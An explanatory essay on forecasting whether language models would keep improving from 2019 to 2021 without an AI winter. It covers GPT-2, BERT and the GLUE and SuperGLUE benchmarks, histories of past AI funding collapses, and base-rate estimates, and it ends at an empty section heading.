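# Would language models keep improving from 2019 to 2021 without an AI winter?

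## The forecast and its terms in early 2019

Artificial intelligence (AI) has twice lost much of its funding after years of high expectations. Researchers call such a period an AI winter, a phrase that dates from 1984. In 2018 and 2019 they disagreed about whether another one was coming. Deep learning, which means training large neural networks on large amounts of data, had attracted money and attention since about 2012, and some researchers thought it was about to stall. Others pointed to language models, programs that learn to predict text, whose scores on standard tests had jumped within a year.

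The forecast at issue runs from January 2019 to December 2021. The window opens a few weeks before OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model named GPT-2, and it takes in the arrival of GPT-3, the successor, in 2020. The forecast contains two claims that are easy to run together:

- The progress claim: language models will keep improving quickly through the end of 2021.
- The funding claim: funding for AI and interest in it will not collapse during those three years.

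Either can hold without the other.

| | Funding and interest hold | Funding and interest collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models keep improving quickly** | Larger models set new records every year, and companies keep hiring people to build them. | Test scores climb, but few customers pay. A recession comes, investors leave, and a few rich laboratories carry on with computers they already own. |
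| **Language models stall** | Scores flatten soon after GPT-2, while companies go on earning money from image recognition, speech recognition and advertising systems that already work. | Larger models stop paying off, driverless cars fail to arrive, and funders decide that the whole field oversold itself. |

Better models attract investors, and investors pay for the computers that train the next models. But these effects take time, and three years is short, so the outcomes in which only one claim holds deserve some probability. The forecast requires both claims to hold, so it can be no more likely than the less likely claim. To use invented figures, someone who gave the progress claim 80 percent and the funding claim 90 percent could give the forecast at most 80 percent. If the two claims were independent, the forecast's probability would be 72 percent.

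### What a language model is and how researchers measure one

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size. To train a network, researchers run it on an example, measure the error, adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this a very large number of times.

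Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (one floating-point operation) or, for large runs, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second, about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$.

A language model is a network that does this with text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and usually its task is to give a probability to every token that might come next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these single predictions:

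$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is $e^{L}$ when the loss $L$ uses the natural logarithm. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in twenty, the same as a random guess among twenty equally likely tokens, would have a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20.

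Loss is convenient for a forecaster because nobody has to write questions or mark answers. But a loss of 3.0 doesn't show whether the model can answer a question about a news story. Researchers test such abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a common score, which they often compare with a human score. In early 2019 the prominent benchmark for English was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine tasks from 2018. In one task the system decides whether one of two sentences follows from the other, and in a second it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The GLUE score is the average over the tasks.

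Pretraining means training a model on a large body of general text before adapting it to a particular task or testing it on one. The adaptation, called fine-tuning, is a second and much shorter round of training on labelled examples. This approach is attractive because labelled examples are scarce and expensive, while plain text is nearly free.

### Where the field stood in February 2019

Until 2017 the leading language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so extra processors help little, and information connecting two distant words has to be preserved through every step in between. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced this design with the transformer. For each position in the text, a transformer weights the other positions by relevance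 (only the earlier ones, if it is predicting the next word) and takes a weighted average of their information. It can process all positions at once during training, and information can pass between any two words in a single step. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

The bigger transformer scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, after training for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors. Vaswani and colleagues put its training compute at $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day. The strongest earlier entry in their comparison, which combined several convolutional networks, scored 41.29 and used roughly fifty times as much compute.

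OpenAI applied the transformer to pretraining in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a model called GPT to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each task with little more than one new output layer. Earlier methods had mostly carried over information about single words or fed a pretrained network's output into a separate design for every task. GPT set records on 9 of 12 datasets with one general design and raised the best GLUE score from 68.9 to 72.8. It did badly where labelled examples were few. On an inference task with about 2,500 of them, it got 56 percent right, while an older system got 61.7 percent.

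Google released its answer to GPT in October 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to restore the originals from the words on both sides, whereas GPT used only the words to the left. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, but the paper's comparison by model size matters more for the forecast. A BERT with 110 million parameters, built to match GPT in size, averaged 79.6 on eight GLUE tasks against GPT's 75.1, and a larger one with 340 million parameters reached 82.1. So about 4.5 points came from the new way of training (and from extra text, since BERT's training data also included Wikipedia), and another 2.5 from size. In early 2019 this could be read either way, because size had helped, but a new idea had helped more, and the timing of new ideas is hard to predict.

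GPT-2 followed on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Both the model and its data were more than ten times the size of GPT's. Unlike GPT and BERT, it could attempt tasks without fine-tuning. Given an article followed by "TL;DR:", it produced something like a summary. It could also write coherently for a page or more, though getting a good sample took a few tries and its stories sometimes included errors such as fires burning under water.

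Radford and colleagues trained the same model design at four sizes and tested each without further training. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | 37.50 |
| 345 million | 55.48% | 26.37 |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 22.05 |
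| 1,542 million | 63.24% | 17.48 |
| Earlier record | 59.23% | 18.3 |

Each increase in model size improved results on both tests, and predictions on held-out text were still improving with more training time. This was probably the best single piece of evidence for the progress claim at the start of the forecast window, though it consisted of four data points from one laboratory. The same paper also contained evidence for scepticism. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50 percent for systems that search documents. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The paper described its performance without fine-tuning as "still far from use-able". OpenAI expected more compute and data to raise the scores further, but presented this as a hypothesis.

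### When a downturn counts as an AI winter

From here on, "AI winter" means a lasting fall in both funding for AI and interest in it. Slower technical progress alone does not count. If it did, a stall in the models would be a winter by definition, whatever happened to funding, and the case in the bottom-left cell of the table above would be impossible.

People often use "AI winter" more loosely, to mean any cooling of enthusiasm. By that definition, a run of sceptical articles or a bad year for driverless cars is enough, and something like that happens almost every year. Two people who had bet on opposite sides could therefore both look back at 2020 and claim to have won. Similarly, someone who wrote in 2018 that the hype would fade may have been right about enthusiasm but wrong about funding.

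In 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, proposed a strict test for an AI winter, which is that annual global investment in AI falls by at least half. People can look up this figure, but one huge acquisition can raise the total for a whole year. Grunewald noted that corporate investment in AI seems to have dropped by 49 percent from 2014 to 2015, just short of his threshold, though hardly anyone remembers those years as a winter. He also conceded that investment could fall by half without much of a winter. For example, if investment triples and then halves, it is still 50 percent above where it began.

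The funding claim therefore gets the strict test with two conditions added. It fails if annual global investment drops, at some point in the window, to half or less of its earlier peak, stays that low for a second year, and measures of interest such as research papers, conference attendance and hiring fall as well. Some outcomes would leave the answer unclear:

- Investment falls by a quarter to a half and stays down.
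- Investment halves for a year and then recovers, or halves while research activity keeps growing.
- Venture capital dries up but large companies spend more on their own laboratories. Deal statistics can miss that spending, and Google built BERT with it.
- The fall begins late in 2021, so that only the figures for 2022 can show whether it lasted.

If a general recession halves AI funding for two years and interest in AI falls with it, that still counts as an AI winter under this test, because the cause doesn't matter.

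### When progress counts as rapid

"Rapid progress" also needs a precise definition, since there is always some test on which the newest model beats the last one. The simplest check is whether the lowest loss on a fixed text, measured under the same conditions, falls in each of the three years. The conditions matter because a model trained on articles similar to the test text has an advantage.

Human-level scores on tests that models failed in 2019 are the more meaningful target. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement compares the model's results with human ones on some of these tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent, while people scored 92 percent or more. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 63 percent and people scored 95 percent or more.

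GLUE shows how easy it is to set too low a target. The full benchmark had no human score until May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019) published one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on each test item. The crowdworkers scored 87.1, while the best model on 24 May scored 83.9. Nangia and Bowman called the human score conservative because the workers were not experts. By early July a model had reached 88.4, so a February forecast of human-level GLUE scores by 2021 would have come true within five months.

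Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement for GLUE. They collected about 30 proposed tasks, dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people, and kept eight. BERT averaged 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, and people averaged 89.8. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close and to require further progress in learning techniques. SuperGLUE is therefore about as fair a target as the period offers, though a forecaster in February could not yet have named it.

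Models reached the target within the forecast window. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Microsoft's DeBERTa model at 90.3, but cautions that this is an average and does not mean the model beat people on every task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the human baselines are unreliable, and notes that for most of the tasks they rest on only 100 test items each. At a true accuracy of 90 percent, a sample of that size has a standard error of three points, so a half-point lead on the average is weak evidence that the model outperformed people. Still, scores rose by nearly 19 points in under two years, which is fast progress whatever the exact human score.

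Test scores can still overstate the general progress of language models in two ways. First, test items can leak into the training text. Radford and colleagues checked for this and found that removing every overlapping LAMBADA passage lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, but the check becomes more important as training sets grow. Second, a technique that suits one test can raise the score on it. Wang and colleagues report that models had long done no better on GLUE's version of the Winograd task than always giving the most common answer, until researchers in 2019 raised the score to 90.4 percent within months by generating extra training examples. This was real progress on the task, but it is weak evidence about language models in general.

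The progress claim holds if loss keeps falling through 2021 and general-purpose models reach human scores on several of the tests they failed in 2019. The result is unclear if loss falls but the test scores do not improve, or if the scores rise only through methods made for a single test.

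## How earlier funding collapses happened, 1966 to 1993

People who expected an AI winter in 2019 usually argued from history. The standard account includes two winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993, and an earlier episode in 1966, when American agencies gave up on machine translation. These episodes had different sponsors and causes, and one of the two winters may not have happened.

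### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The translations read well, but the sentences were short and came from a small prepared set, mostly about chemistry and fuel. Over the next decade the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid about a dozen universities and companies to develop machine translation for real scientific papers. The hope was to produce English that readers could not distinguish from an American scientist's writing.

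The agencies eventually wanted advice on what their funding was producing, and in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee reasoned that a government could pay for this research either as science or to get cheaper and better translation. It decided that the agencies had mostly had the practical aim in mind, and judging the research by that aim largely determined its verdict.

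The practical case for machine translation was weak. Washington had no shortage of translators. About 500 people registered with the US Employment Service there wanted translation work, and the service had no requests for a full-time translator. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than human translations. In a reading test cited by ALPAC, people given uncorrected machine translations of physics papers read 21 percent more slowly and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than people given human translations. Human correction narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 percent. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine output, while outside translators charged $33.

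ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation was not in prospect, but it did not recommend abandoning research on language and computers. Some at the Academy feared that readers would think it had, so Pierce added a statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres. He wanted the work done on a fairly large scale, because experiments with miniature models of language had misled people before.

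The committee counted $19.8 million of government spending on machine translation over about a decade. The true figure was probably nearer $12 or $13 million, as Hutchins argued in *ALPAC* (1996), since the total included linguistics with little connection to translation and Air Force grants that seem to have gone largely on computer equipment. ALPAC's yearly figures also show that the biggest sponsor had wavered well before the report came out:

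| Fiscal year | Air Force spending on machine translation, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.5 |
| 1960 | 1.4 |
| 1961 | 0.93 |
| 1962 | 0.56 |
| 1963 | 0.6 |
| 1964 | 2.05 |
| 1965 | 0.68 |

Air Force spending fell by more than half and stayed down for two years before ALPAC first met, then recovered for one year and fell again. Hutchins lists projects that ended before ALPAC's report at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan (1962) and at Harvard (1964), and notes that Georgetown, whose system ALPAC singled out for criticism, received no funding after 1963. The report seems to have come near the end of the funding decline rather than started it.

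Machine translation in the United States went without substantial funding for about twenty years after the ALPAC report, and for a long time researchers preferred not to admit an interest in the subject. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report, found projects left at only a few American institutions. The University of Texas continued until 1975, and work also went on in Europe and Japan. Systems already in service kept running. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an Air Force base in Ohio were among the places still producing thousands of usable translations a year, using methods based on research nearly twenty years old. Troike thought ALPAC's conclusion was not strictly justified, but he called the cut timely because the existing programmes had largely exhausted their possibilities.

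### The Lighthill report and British funding

Britain's funding collapse followed in 1973. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The Edinburgh group was also pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US researchers in the field used, and the council was worried about cost, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for a review from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids who had never worked on AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers and finished in July 1972. The council published his report in 1973 with several replies.

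In the *Lighthill Report* (1973) he divided the field into three kinds of work:

- Advanced automation, meaning machines that do a definite job, such as reading printed characters.
- Computer models of the brain and nervous system.
- Building robots, by which he meant any device or program that imitates a human ability, such as coordinating hand and eye, without doing useful work. This was supposed to connect automation with brain research.

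Lighthill found respectable though disappointing results in automation and brain modelling. He thought robot building had achieved much less and that its supporters had trouble justifying it. In his view, little besides robot building held AI together as a single field, so a council that agreed with him could fund automation as engineering and brain modelling as biology, without an AI programme.

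His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as its problem gets bigger. If there are ten possible moves at every step, a plan of six steps has a million versions and a plan of twelve steps has a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further. Lighthill argued that programs avoided this only when their designers put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He treated this need for specific knowledge as a setback for AI, because researchers had hoped for general methods. A few years later, it became the founding idea of the expert-system boom.

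Lighthill also cited the Academy's ALPAC report and called machine translation the source of the field's most notorious disappointments, so he was using a negative judgement about one application in the United States as evidence against a whole field in Britain. Researchers had helped his case by writing to him in 1972 that machines might reach all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000.

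The independence of Lighthill's review is disputed. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that it was meant to help the council decide on requests for support. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If Haigh is right, the council lost faith before the critique, much as the Air Force had. But a steer is well short of a predetermined verdict. Agar also stresses that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to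 practical problems, so Lighthill might have reached similar conclusions without the steer.

Eleven American researchers, from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere, wrote to Flowers in protest in May 1973, and Michie complained into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. But the overview that now accompanies Lighthill's text describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and at the funding council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued at a smaller scale, and the next attempt at a major programme began only in 1982. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, was among those who then argued for rebuilding. Agar records that he co-wrote a report in October 1982 recommending a significant upgrade of the staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

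### The change in American defence research

In the United States, far more money was at stake, and it came from fewer sources. In the 1960s, more than half of the world's spending on AI reportedly came from a single Pentagon office, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and most of its AI money went to MIT and Stanford, as Haigh notes. J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, had been on the MIT faculty, and he later returned there to run an ARPA-funded project before going back to ARPA for a second term. The agency held no formal competitions and asked for no specific results. This informal funding gave researchers unusual freedom, but it also left the leading laboratories exposed to any change of rules in Washington.

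During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about military influence on universities and barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the ban to 1973, though in 1969 Congress had already passed the Mansfield Amendment, a similar rule for all defence research. ARPA became DARPA (the D stands for Defense), more responsibility for basic research moved to the NSF, and DARPA's grants came with more conditions. The rule covered all of the agency's research, so Congress could pass it without judging whether AI was working.

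A robot project at the Stanford Research Institute was among those that lost ARPA funding. Peter Hart, one of its researchers, then moved into expert systems, first with a program for geologists and later with a company of his own. People with his skills could switch to a better-funded part of AI, so the field as a whole declined less than the word "collapse" suggests.

Haigh considers it unclear whether, or how, Lighthill's report contributed to these cuts. Popular histories often say it did, by spreading doubt to American funders. The report cannot have caused the 1969 amendment, which came before Lighthill started writing. It may still have made ARPA's managers ask harder questions, but that effect is hard to separate from the legal pressure they were already under. The depth of the cuts is also uncertain. Haigh describes the new conditions on grants but gives no totals for AI spending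 before and after.

### Whether the 1970s were an AI winter

Haigh argues more broadly that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. In his view, historians have concentrated on a few famous laboratories whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. If those laboratories suffered, AI researchers would remember the period as a disaster even while the field was growing everywhere else.

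Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years, it had about 3,500. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh adds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

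These figures measure interest in AI well but funding poorly, because a student who has never received a grant can join a society, and so can a programmer at a bank. The membership figures are compatible with deep cuts at MIT and Stanford, where the damage is usually said to have occurred, and Haigh accepts that people there may have suffered. A large grant can also matter more than the share of researchers it supports would suggest, since AI research in the 1970s depended on expensive computers that few other institutions could buy.

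Computer science as a whole was also growing quickly. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject around 1971 and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20 percent a year. SIGART's membership grew by about 23 percent a year from 1973 to 1978. AI was therefore growing much faster than ACM, and roughly as fast as the supply of new computer science graduates. A field in general collapse would have struggled to grow at that rate.

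For this forecast, an AI winter requires a lasting fall in both funding and interest. Interest in AI rose through the 1970s, so the decade doesn't qualify, however deep ARPA's cuts were. The case for a winter in Britain is stronger, at least in its universities and funding council. Machine translation also had a winter, but it was only one application, and work on AI in general continued.

### The expert-system boom

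Nobody disputes the collapse of the late 1980s, which followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Their leading promoter was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group had built DENDRAL. To make an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and loaded them into an inference engine, the part of the program that applies the rules to a case. The engineer then ran test cases, traced each mistake to the rule that caused it, and asked the specialist for a correction. Feigenbaum claimed a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

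His group also found that the engine could be separated from the rules. They removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and kept the rest as a general tool called EMYCIN. A software company could sell an engine like this, and the customer would add rules about insurance, oil wells or whatever else its business involved.

The best advertisement for expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order DEC's VAX computers in many combinations, and XCON turned each order into a workable list of parts, at first with 480 rules. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems reported that XCON had cut months from delivery times. DEC said that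 XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Investors funded dozens of start-ups. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, McDermott founded one, and Hart recalled that a new firm seemed to appear every week. Two companies that came out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors built to run Lisp. Most American AI researchers used this programming language. Large corporations set up AI groups, and anyone with a few months of experience could find a well-paid job.

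Governments joined in, largely out of fear of Japan. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project aimed to build new kinds of computer, including one that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present it as a threat to American industry and called for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, having promised Congress direct military applications. One of the tests was a self-driving vehicle. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

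AI now had many more sponsors than when ARPA dominated, but venture investors, manufacturers and defence officials were mostly backing the same approach, hand-written rules. They took encouragement from one another's spending and from the same few success stories.

### The "Dark Ages" panel of 1984

Some researchers saw the danger at the height of the boom. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". He said researchers were deeply uneasy that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He also described a worst case for the next five years, which some people were calling the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

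Haigh quotes McDermott's scenario and writes that by the end of the decade it was taking place just as described. Most of it did come true, although the match is looser than that:

| What McDermott feared in 1984 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail. | DARPA dropped the vehicle project at the end of 1987 and moved its attention to high-performance computing. Its speech recognition work had gone well. |
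| The Fifth Generation leads nowhere, and Japan's government gets out of computing. | The project wound down in the early 1990s without displacing conventional computers. Japan went on supporting computer research. |
| Every start-up fails, and large companies lose interest. | The market for expert-system software proved unsustainable, and few companies could keep up the investment. |
| Money for anything connected with AI disappears, and researchers rename their projects. | Funding fell sharply in the United States. Work on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. |

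McDermott called the scenario unlikely and offered it as a warning, so it should not count as a successful forecast. But he identified how the failure could spread. A visible military project would disappoint, sponsors would notice one another leaving, and the backlash would reach researchers who had made no promises.

### How the expert-system market failed

Even XCON, which was a success, shows what went wrong. It was meant to replace scarce experts, but its configuration rules were correct only while the products stayed the same. Whenever the manufacturer introduced a new disk drive or cabinet, a different kind of expert, who understood both the products and the rule language, had to add rules for it and check that they didn't conflict with the old ones.

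By 1989, according to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and supporting software for its internal expert systems. DEC could afford this. If its claimed savings of $40 million are right, they come to about $680,000 per person. The comparison is rough, because the savings are DEC's own figure and cover two systems, while the staff maintained all of them, but it still leaves a wide margin over the cost of employing them.

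Most buyers had no such margin. Suppose, for illustration, that a smaller company's expert system saves $400,000 a year but needs four specialists, who cost $100,000 each with overheads. Even if the system works as advertised, the company gains nothing. The boom made this worse, because so many firms were hiring that the shortage of AI specialists pushed up wages. Many companies never had a working system, because they couldn't build up the skills to use the software they had bought.

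A company could buy the software, spend the next year or two writing rules, and only then learn how much work it took to keep them up to date. Meanwhile, suppliers could report rising sales to first-time buyers, which is probably why the market looked healthy for several years even though many of its customers would not buy again.

The makers of Lisp machines were in a worse position. They depended on the same customers, and by about 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp fast enough for much less money, so companies that still wanted expert systems no longer needed special hardware. DARPA retreated at almost the same time, because of Reagan-era budget cuts as well as disappointing results. The commercial decline took longer. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about the industry's "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" as evidence of the American downturn.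 The headline better fits an industry that was still growing while shedding staff than one that had already disappeared.

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems and in much the same way. Haigh points out that both technologies began as bold ideas that many people doubted, had impressive prototypes from university and industrial laboratories, and were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. Yet database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Haigh attributes the failure of expert systems to the skills they demanded from customers. The two products also differ in what a customer has to supply. A clerk can add a new order to a database without changing how it works, whereas a new rule can alter the conclusions an expert system draws from its other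 rules. One database product could also serve almost any business, while each expert system needed its own interviews and rules.

### How far the damage spread after 1987

This time interest fell along with funding. In the English-language books that Google has scanned, "expert systems" was as common a phrase at its peak in the late 1980s as "artificial intelligence". Use of both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 references to artificial intelligence had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still declining. Haigh also notes that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, from 1995 to 2010.

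Counting words exaggerates the fall, however. If researchers rename their projects, as McDermott expected, the old name disappears from print while some of the work continues. Neural network researchers already used other labels, because their field was outside mainstream AI during the boom. Awards are an even slower measure, because they often come decades after the research. Teaching held up better. A model curriculum that ACM published with another engineering society in 1991 listed AI and robotics among ten areas that every computer science student should cover, though it gave them only nine hours of lectures. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

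The late 1980s are still the clearest case of an AI winter, because commercial demand, government support and public interest all fell and took many years to recover. But it would be difficult to judge whether the period meets the strict test for the funding claim, which requires annual global investment to halve and stay down for a second year. Haigh documents abandoned programmes and failing companies but gives no yearly investment figures.

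### Why the cases give mechanisms but no rate

Case histories are useful for showing how a collapse can happen. The Air Force table shows that a sponsor can pull back before the famous critique appears, and DEC's maintenance staff show that a market can fail even when the product works. ARPA's new rules came from a quarrel over the military and the universities, so a forecaster watching only the technology would have missed them. Someone in 2019 could have looked for each of these.

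These episodes can't show how often funding collapses. Historians picked them because they ended badly, and nobody has assembled a matching list of cases in which researchers overpromised, critics complained and funders kept paying. Relational databases would belong on that list, and DARPA's speech recognition work might too. Without the list, the fact that inflated promises preceded every collapse is weak evidence of how likely such promises are to be followed by one.

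The number of collapses is uncertain. There were four if we include those limited to a single application or country: machine translation, British AI, ARPA's cutbacks and the collapse of the late 1980s. Haigh would count only the last as a winter for AI in general. The four are also not independent, since Lighthill cited ALPAC, and the promoters of expert systems started from the same lesson about specialised knowledge that Lighthill had used against the field. A starting probability for 2019 to 2021, calculated by dividing the number of collapses by a number of years, therefore depends on which of these events we count.

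## What the earlier collapses imply for a three-year forecast

A forecaster in early 2019 who wanted a starting probability for an AI winter had to estimate a rate from one or two past events. That estimate depends at least as much on the choice of years as on the choice of events.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose winters begin at random, at a constant average rate. If $k$ winters began in $T$ years, the simplest estimate of the rate is $k/T$ a year. Now divide the next three years into $n$ short, equal intervals. The chance that a winter begins in any one of them is about $3k/(nT)$, so the chance of getting through all of them is $(1-3k/(nT))^n$. As the intervals shrink, this approaches $e^{-3k/T}$. The chance of at least one onset in three years is therefore

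$$P = 1 - e^{-3k/T}$$

Histories of AI usually start with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 63 years to the end of 2018. In the standard account, two winters began in that time, so $3k/T$ is 6/63, or 0.095, and $P$ is 9 percent. A cruder method is to divide the 63 years into 21 blocks of three years. A winter began in two of them, or 9.5 percent. Haigh accepts only the winter of the late 1980s, which lowers the chance to 5 percent.

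Both figures treat every year alike. But a funding collapse needs a boom to end, and in 2019 AI was in one, so the quiet years may be irrelevant. Counting only boom years roughly doubles the estimates:

| Years counted | Number of years | Onsets | Chance of an onset in three years | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years, 1956–2018 | 63 | 2 | 9% | 1–29% |
| All years, leaving out a 1970s winter | 63 | 1 | 5% | 0.1–23% |
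| Boom years: 1956–1973, 1980–1986, 2012–2018 | 32 | 2 | 17% | 2–49% |
| Boom years, if the 1970s were not a winter: 1956–1986, 2012–2018 | 38 | 1 | 8% | 0.2–36% |

The last column shows how little can be inferred from one or two events. At the upper limit of the first interval, winters would begin about every nine years on average, yet a 63-year history would still contain two or fewer about one time in forty. The intervals also assume that the counts are correct and the rate is constant, so the real uncertainty is larger.

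Refining the formula changes the estimate less than changing the historical data does. A common Bayesian method, which starts by assuming almost nothing about the rate and updates on the two onsets, gives 11 percent for the first row instead of 9. Switching to boom years adds eight points, and dropping the 1970s subtracts four.

The length of the quiet periods is also unclear. The usual dates put the end of the second winter in 1993, but Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, combined sixteen published diagrams of AI's history and found that they typically show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen object that those years included a wave of research on making web pages readable by software agents. Their combined curve can't settle the dates, because they rescaled every diagram to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest, which makes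 a mild dip in one diagram look as deep as a collapse in another. If the winters ended in 1980 and 1993, and we count every year outside them as one in which a winter could have begun, there are 50 such years and the two-onset estimate is 11 percent.

Comparing 2019 with past boom years can mislead, because historians choose that label with hindsight, just as they chose the collapses. A period when funding rose and then levelled off may never be called a boom, and leaving such periods out makes booms look more dangerous than they were. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert-system boom with the present one, describes three ways a boom can end: expectations collapse, expectations settle slowly at a realistic level, or the technology lives up to them. Only the first produces a winter, and the calculation includes no count of the other two.

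Other technologies provide more cases. Haigh pointed out in a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM that early predictions about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing were also too optimistic, but that those fields eventually surpassed them. Senator gives the internet as his example of a boom that the technology justified, but internet companies still lost most of their funding after 2000. A technology can therefore succeed eventually and still go through a funding collapse first.

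A forecaster could instead count all four collapses from the previous section. Four collapses in 63 years imply a 17 percent chance of at least one in a three-year period, but that figure includes milder events, because none of the smaller collapses halved AI investment worldwide. Nobody has annual global figures for the larger collapses, so even the 9 percent may be the chance of something milder than a winter under the strict test.

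A starting estimate of around 10 percent for another collapse is reasonable. Because it rests on so few events, evidence about 2019 itself should shift it easily.

### Hanson's comparison with earlier booms

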